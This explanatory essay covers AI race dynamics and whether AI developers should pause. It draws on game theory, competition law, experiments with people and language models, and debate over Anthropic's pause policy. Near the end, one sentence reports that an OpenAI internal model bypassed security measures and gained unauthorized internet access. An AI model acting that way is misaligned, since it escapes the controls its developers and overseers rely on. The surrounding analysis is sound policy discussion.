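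Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry's view as "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". That may be true of what one company can achieve, but companies face commercial pressure, not force, so each is still responsible for the risk it adds. They also have more power than anyone else in the industry to bring about an agreement, which makes them responsible for trying to get one.

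### Talk of a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talking about AI as a race could itself be dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites the 2018 paper among works arguing that such rhetoric may undermine cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the rhetoric can be self-fulfilling.

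The stag hunt shows how this could happen. In the example with the well, a household does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A government with the same payoffs will hold back if it is 75 per cent sure that its rival will. If speeches and headlines lower that figure to 60 per cent, it will race, and its rival will then have a reason to race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would not change the government's choice, because racing is better whatever the rival does. The objection is therefore strongest if Katzke and Futerman are right that rival states are in a stag hunt.

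Fear of a rival does influence policy. EconoTimes reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes arrangements that could make competition less like an arms race, such as shared safety benchmarks, joint efforts to find faults in models and a promise to share extraordinary profits.

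Avoiding the word "race" won't help if the rival is in fact racing, and a government that wrongly trusts its rival may fall badly behind. Better evidence of what the rival is doing would help in both cases. The language of the commons can also lead companies to expect either more or less restraint from their rivals. A company that keeps hearing that nobody can stop alone will expect its rivals to continue, but it may expect more restraint if those rivals' chief executives say publicly that they would accept a common limit.

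### Safety agreement or cartel

Companies may also have selfish reasons to want a common limit. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen said big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in AI (Fortune, 2023). His business partner Ben Horowitz defended open-source models as essential to competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). Both men invest in technology companies, so they have interests of their own.

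Other critics have less to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry design its own rules. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices it already follows. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

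EconoTimes adds that a slowdown might delay stricter laws and would give the leading companies time to earn back what they spent on their existing models. It also says that expensive safety standards and chip export limits could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up.

The pasture example shows why the suspicion is reasonable. The number of animals can stand for the amount two companies sell, and the value of each animal for the price. Suppose customers will pay 120 for the first unit and 1 less for each additional one, and the companies have no costs. If the companies compete, they sell 80 units at a price of 40 and earn 3,200 between them. If they agree to sell only 60, the price rises to 60 and they earn 3,600, a gain of 400, but their customers lose 1,400. The companies still face a prisoner's dilemma, but the public is better off if they fail to cooperate.

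Companies that want to form a cartel and companies that want to prevent a disaster may therefore both ask for a limit that binds all of them. Lobbying for a joint slowdown fits either motive, which weakens the test proposed by the critics who see no gap. But a selfish motive doesn't show that the limit is bad. American makers of substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons supported the Kigali Amendment, which was good for the climate as well as for them. In the example, an agreement that prevented more than 1,000 of harm to outsiders would leave people better off in total.

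Competition law generally doesn't allow companies to make that judgement themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause in developing and releasing models could well count as an agreement to limit output.

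Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a company that lost could have to pay triple damages.

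A company that slows down on its own doesn't break such a law, because it has made no agreement with anyone. The legal risk of a joint pause rises with each feature that would make it work, such as firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, because these help to prove that there was an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's call for a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the US government to permit talks between the companies.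 Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the companies have nobody to ask for such permission in Europe.

Felstead doesn't want AI companies to have a general exemption from competition law, because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion. New guidance from the competition authorities could help, but he thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified levels of capability, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A law would also meet Karpf's main objection, as long as the companies didn't write it.

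## How people and AI models behave in experiments on shared danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back because a disaster would end the profits of both. Researchers have tested whether a shared danger restrains real people too, mostly with small groups and small sums of money.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) reported the best-known of these experiments in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. The researchers put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every student paid 0, 2 or 4 euros into their group's shared account. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they risked losing it all. The chance of loss was 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for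 another ten and 10 per cent for the rest, and the students knew which applied to them.

An equal share of the target is 20 euros, or 2 euros a round. The table compares what a student can expect if everyone pays that share and if nobody pays.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays 20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
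| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups facing a 10 per cent risk of loss were better off keeping their money, and those facing a 50 per cent risk had nothing to gain on average by paying. At 90 per cent, success was worth five times as much on average as paying nothing, yet half of those groups still failed.

The groups could have failed without anyone being greedy, because at a 90 per cent risk of loss the game is a stag hunt for six people. A student whose five partners are going to pay 100 euros between them does best to pay the last 20. If the partners are going to pay nothing, the student cannot reach 120 alone and does best to keep all 40.

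The danger restrained people only when it was very likely. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI, 5 to 10 per cent, are at the bottom of this range. However, the break-even point depends on the price of safety, which was half of the students' money. If reaching the target had cost them a tenth of their money, paying would have been worthwhile at any risk above 10 per cent.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

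Milinski's students knew that 120 euros would make them safe, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups still cooperated when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

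A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, shows why. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at 0.10 euros and ten more at 1 euro. Each chip bought paid 0.05 euros to every player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each player lost 15 euros.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys 15 chips, for 6 euros in total, the group just reaches the threshold and is safe. A player who buys one chip fewer saves 1 euro but loses 15 euros, so nobody wants to cheat. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

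If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.15 euros to each player. Every chip also pays each player 0.05 euros, so the buyer gains 0.20 euros, less than an expensive chip costs. But the ten players together gain 2 euros, more than the chip costs, so the uncertainty turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

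If the range of possible thresholds is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth

15/*w* + 0.05

to its buyer, which is more than its price of 1 euro only if *w* is below about 16. The results come from Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, who describe the experiment in detail.

| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
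|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | About 15, if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.20 | 0% |

Each row had only ten groups, but cooperation disappeared just where the calculation predicted it would. This is bad news for AI developers, whose uncertainty is surely wider than a range of 140 to 160.

By the same formula, if each player stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15, an expensive chip would be worth 1.55 even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A group can therefore keep cooperating under more uncertainty when its members have more to lose relative to what they give up by holding back. A company that expects to survive a disaster probably won't hold back without knowing where the danger begins, but it might if it expected the disaster to destroy it.

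Better information might also help. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a version of Milinski's game with 40 Australian dollars each. Players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the group fell short of its target. They could announce what they thought the group should pay and what they would pay themselves, though these promises weren't binding.

When players knew the target was 120 dollars, nine of the ten groups reached it. When the target could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, only three groups paid 120 or more. In two further sets of ten groups, players started with the same range and received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between 84 and 156 dollars made little difference, with four groups reaching 120. When the warning narrowed it to between 108 and 132 dollars, seven groups reached 120.

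The difference between seven groups and three could be chance, although the second warning clearly raised payments in the rest of the game. Even then, only two of the ten groups paid the 132 dollars, or 22 dollars per player, needed to be completely safe. If developers behaved the same way, tests of AI models would have to locate the danger very precisely, and companies would still leave themselves little margin for error.

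Hurlstone and colleagues also report that, across several such experiments, players who are uncertain about the threshold pledge less than they think the group needs and then pay less than they pledged. When the threshold is known, what players think is needed, what they pledge and what they pay are close together. A company's public commitment to safety may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when nobody knows how much safety is enough.

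### Language models in the same game

AI agents increasingly make choices on people's behalf, so they may face situations like these. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play Milinski's game. Each group consisted of six copies of the same model, and the chance of losing everything was set at 11 levels from zero to certainty.

Four of the models paid about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid far more than the group needed. All but GPT-5.6 Luna paid even when there was no risk. Several models could identify which choice would earn more at a given risk, but kept paying the same amount.

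The instructions made a large difference. With a neutrally worded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 18 units when there was no risk. When the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered, it paid 0.3 units at no risk but still paid about 20 at a risk of 10 per cent, which costs more than it saves on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid clearly more as the risk grew, from about 8 units at 10 per cent to about 20 at 90 per cent.

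These models cooperated more reliably than Milinski's students, but mostly out of something like habit, which can be fragile. Copies of Qwen3-235B paid their share for nine rounds, but nearly all paid nothing in the last one, so they reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never failed, but groups of five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku tended to pay slightly more than their share, so they could make up for the same shortfall. An agreement among AI developers that was only just strict enough would likewise fail if one of them fell slightly short.

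### A race in which only the winner can crash

Players in these games share a danger but don't compete for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han studied the opposite case in an online experiment where pairs of people played companies in a technology race.

In each round, each player chooses safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also pays more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player in front at the end wins 100 units, worth 2 pounds, or the two split the prize if they are level.

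The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner who chose unsafe development in half of the rounds would face a 45 per cent chance if the maximum were 90 per cent. Players who come second, or who never choose unsafe development, face no setback.

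The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished: 97 with a maximum of 10 per cent, 104 with 60 per cent and 139 with 90 per cent. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict who would choose unsafe development, but it didn't.

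The rules of the game may explain why the higher maximum did so little. If two players are safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 59. If one is unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even under the highest maximum, and can expect about 99. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7. Players therefore have a strong incentive to take a little risk, as long as their rival doesn't do the same.

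Players tended to copy their opponents' unsafe choices. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, emphasizes another result, which has weaker evidence. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe if both players had been safe in the previous round, but the effect was only just statistically significant. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either as proof of cause and effect.

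Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the experiment also isn't a test of a commons. A player's unsafe choices can deprive the rival of the prize but can't cause the rival a setback, so the results don't show how people would behave if an unsafe winner could ruin both players.

The experiments suggest that competition can lead people to accept serious risks to themselves, and that one competitor's haste can make others hurry too. But the players were individuals with a few pounds at stake and two minutes to decide. A company has safety staff, lawyers and investors who can argue with its chief executive, and a government usually has more time.

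### The same race with AI players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran this race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

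The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The next table shows the share of unsafe choices under each maximum risk for the five models with published figures. The human figures exclude the first round.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
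| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 changed its play the most, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90. The Gemini models also became more careful, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed. Even a model with a humanlike average did not vary its play as much as a group of people did. When the researchers sorted all the games into 11 common patterns of play, the human players showed all 11, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

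One sentence in the prompt could affect the models' choices more than the danger did. When that sentence described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone using such models to predict how companies will race could get almost any answer by changing the description.

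Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although several of the formal models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous. This is a weak test of that prediction because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

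It is also unclear how well the AI players understood the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent.

### Role-playing an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which people play leaders of governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games from 2020 to 2024. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues concluded that races were destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, companies' interests could clash with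 those of their governments, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These facilitated games are much closer to how states deal with one another than a choice between two buttons, and they can reveal ways for an agreement to break down that simpler games leave out. They are weaker evidence of how often agreements would break down in reality, because the facilitators help decide how dangerous a race turns out to be, and so the outcomes partly reflect their views. The 43 games were also not a controlled comparison of races with and without a shared danger.

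## Whether one AI developer should slow down alone

Without an agreement, each AI developer has to decide whether to slow down while its rivals carry on. The usual argument against slowing down is that someone worse would build the same technology instead. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, warning that a developer slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious ones kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

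### "If we stop, someone worse will do it"

The argument has three premises:

1. If a careful developer stops, a rival will soon build what it would have built.
2. The rival is less careful, so a disaster becomes more likely.
3. Being ahead gives a careful developer time to make its systems safe, or influence over other companies and governments, and it would lose these by stopping.

Roger Dearnaley put rough figures on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He imagines about an 80 per cent chance that things go well if a careful company develops AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if anyone else does. Suppose the careful company also has an even chance of beating its one rival. The chance of disaster is then 30 per cent if it keeps going (the average of 20 and 40 per cent), and 40 per cent if it stops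 and the rival carries on.

If the rival is just as careful, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether or not the company stops. The argument against stopping therefore rests mainly on the claim that the rival is less careful. Without that claim, it shows only that stopping makes no difference, which is the excuse Thompson's official gives for signing a bad order that a colleague would have signed anyway. The benefits of a lead depend on the same claim, because extra time and influence reduce the danger only if the leading company uses them better than its rival would.

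Every AI company can believe that it is the most careful one. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. If three companies each believe this, at least two are wrong, but all three have a reason not to slow down alone.

Rivals may also not fully take the place of a developer that stops. If the leader is three months ahead and stops, the next company needs about three months to reach the same point. With one fewer competitor, the remaining companies may hurry less. In Gan's model, where the labs are equally careful, a race between two labs is less dangerous than a race between three. In Dearnaley's case, stopping alone would make everyone safer if it brought the rival's 40 per cent below 30.

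### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause AI development in some circumstances, whatever its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next capability level before the required safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

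Anthropic gave up this promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

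The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that could automate research. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, records of all its critical development work and published reports on the risks. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It makes further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

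These passages are also in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current in December. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, disputed whether Anthropic's earlier promise had been unconditional. Anthropic's account supports those who thought it was, since it says the earlier commitments applied "without regard to" what other developers did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz preferred that the company retreat openly rather than silently, but objected that it would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

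### Scott Alexander against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition of it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue. Its worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others won't.

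Alexander wants a pause too, but a joint one. His first choice is an agreement among everyone, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). These companies would first build a lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they would stop together to work on safety, then release a system just before the less careful companies catch up.

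He had complained before that people confuse joint pauses with one-sided ones. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, but the opponent keeps asking what happens when China races ahead.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, so much of the hope lies in careful companies doing well without a pause. If those companies stop and their worried employees leave, that hope is gone. Alexander also doubts that a company stopping on its own makes a global pause more likely.

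On Dearnaley's figures, the risk of disaster is 30 per cent if the careful company carries on and 40 per cent if it alone stops for good. Suppose that a general pause would cut the risk to 10 per cent, but will happen only if the careful company stops first. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the others are more than one-third likely to follow. If the rival's chance of causing a disaster is 25 per cent instead of 40, that threshold falls to one-sixth.

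The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, argues that precautions such as delays and closer monitoring are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If he is right about that, a lead of a few months now may be worth little, because another company could be ahead by the time the danger arrives. (A company called Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this didn't affect his views.)

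Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause will probably not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he distinguishes everyone following SURA from a few more people following it. If every worried person left the industry, the careful companies might lose their ability to make AI safe. One more resignation wouldn't do that. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help on balance even without a global pause.

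### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. On 3 November, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) set out a better version, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also stopped running smaller experiments meant to improve capabilities. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and it starts training again if other companies don't pause in response.

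The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits every company. It can later improve the definition with others who want to join.

If the pause fails, the company loses part of its position. Suppose its chance of finishing first falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The chance of disaster then rises from 30 to 32 per cent.

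| | Chance of disaster if others don't follow | How likely others must be to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry on** | 30% | – |
| **Stop for good** | 40% | More than 33% |
| **Pause, then resume** | 32% | More than 9% |

Because the company can resume, a pause is worth trying even when success is unlikely. If the failed pause instead cut the company's chance of finishing first to 25 per cent, the figure in the last row would be 20 per cent. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can likewise risk testing its rival because it can start racing again.

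Irving doesn't think it would be any easier to get companies to promise that they will pause if others do, even though such a promise requires nothing of them until somebody else acts. To keep it, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies don't usually make decisions on evidence like that.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If every developer made such commitments and waited until it was confident that the others would slow down too, they could all keep racing without breaking their word. A developer that pauses first gives the others something to observe and respond to.

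Under Irving's plan, the company that pauses still has to judge whether its rivals have done enough to justify continuing the pause. But it can say in advance when it will make that judgement, and its rivals know that their conduct will affect it.

### Duty, coalitions and analogies

Other critics object to the kind of reasoning Alexander uses. Mowshowitz starts from the position that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He says he isn't a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, but he thinks building such a thing is wrong by a deontologist's standards.

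In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, appeals to a principle he learned partly from Alexander's essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised argument because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks the plan to build up a lead fails this test because a Chinese laboratory or an American nationalist could also reason that AI is dangerous and that the good side must therefore get it first.

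He blames a shift from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco area. He believes they used to look for rules that people with different values could accept, and now rely on a small group they trust to win. This is a good objection to racing without offering a joint pause. It is weaker against Alexander, who would prefer a general agreement and asks what to do if nobody can get one.

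*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply, in which he says he has always favoured bargains that benefit both sides, but that the failure of a bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He thinks both big American parties lie constantly, yet he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or its soldiers to desert. He wants nuclear disarmament, but not by one country while its enemies keep their weapons. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if good people left.

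Ben Pace replied on 3 December with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. He also imagines working for an AI safety company that starts to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

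The two sets of analogies differ in where the danger comes from. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians from an invader and doesn't carry a 20 per cent chance of killing them all by accident, whereas Pace's citizens and doomsday company are themselves dangerous. An AI developer could resemble either, depending on how much safer it is than its rival. If its system had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the rival's had a 40 per cent chance, the comparison with Ukraine would be reasonable. At 35 and 40 per cent, Pace's analogies would be closer. At 20 and 40 per cent, neither would fit well, because the developer would halve the danger but still impose an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it.

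### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's work on somewhat different grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He argues that a company can show that careful practices are possible, and that market forces will then push its rivals to adopt them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

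Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, since leading gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He wants to slow AI development down, but he thinks stopping or pausing it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible.

Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races to superintelligence to set a good example draws others into racing too, not only into following its example. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low to justify this. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

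There is some evidence for the influence Amodei describes. GovAI reports that AI laws in California, New York and the European Union built on safety frameworks like Anthropic's. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, also concludes that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Anthropic published its framework in 2023, when OpenAI had the best model. This suggests a company can set an example without being ahead, as Amodei accepts in a footnote.

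A developer can also use its influence for other ends. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation, including proposals to require policies like its own. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei called for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules in most areas.

### Would others follow?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the autumn of 2026 without a binding agreement. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorized internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay the same day proposing limits on how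 far AI should surpass human intelligence.

These delays show that a leading company can withstand a pause in training of some weeks, but not that one company's pause caused another's. OpenAI was responding to its own incident, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. Altman and Brockman's essay shows agreement about the danger, but proposing limits is easier than delaying again.

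Rivals also have to believe that a pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished this stage of training for some new models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages anyway, a question few people outside the company could answer.

The delay was also short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. If a rival ignored a pause that short, that would not show how it would respond to one that lasted a year.

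### Does a lead buy safety?

Anthropic's delay is also an example of a company using its lead to work on safety. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. It is not yet known how much safer the delay will make the next model.

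A single company may not have a large enough lead to slow down for long. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it most needs one, which is shorter than even the present delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, which alone would take up about half of a one-month lead.

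Alexander's plan would give the careful companies more time than one company would get by trying to win, because if they stopped together, only companies outside the group could catch up. But the plan requires competitors who have just spent years trying to get ahead of each other to trust each other at the most dangerous moment.

The lead also helps only if the company holding it is more careful than its rivals. CA23 thinks Anthropic's present models are plainly better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. This is relevant evidence, but a company that is better at making today's chatbots behave might be no better at controlling a system much more capable than its staff.

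### Do resignations move governments?

Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that people help by leaving the major labs and raising the alarm. Resignations have attracted attention. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and news organizations around the world reported it. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race ends in disaster. US Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it.

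It is much harder to show that these departures changed what governments did. Hinton left six months before Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, but ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause had also alarmed politicians by then. In September 2026, President Trump still rejected calls for a slowdown. Employees can also speak up without resigning, as the 1,300 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

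The effect of a resignation depends on the job. A company that loses someone who makes models more capable may slow down a little until it finds a replacement. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may go just as fast with fewer people looking for faults. Under SURA as Alexander defines it, both should quit, but the case for quitting is clearly stronger for the person working on capabilities.

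### Taking part in order to lessen the harm

People also disagree about whether it is right to take part in something wrong to make it less bad, so better evidence on these questions wouldn't end the dispute. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener man will take it and work faster. Williams thought that adding up the results leaves out the important fact that George himself would be making the weapons.

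George's case is easier than an AI developer's in one way, because he would slow the work down by taking the job, whereas a careful company that competes for the lead may speed everyone up. The company also profits from concluding that it should carry on, so it has reason to distrust its own judgement that its rivals are worse. Mowshowitz's demand for a very good reason is sensible here even for people who care only about results.

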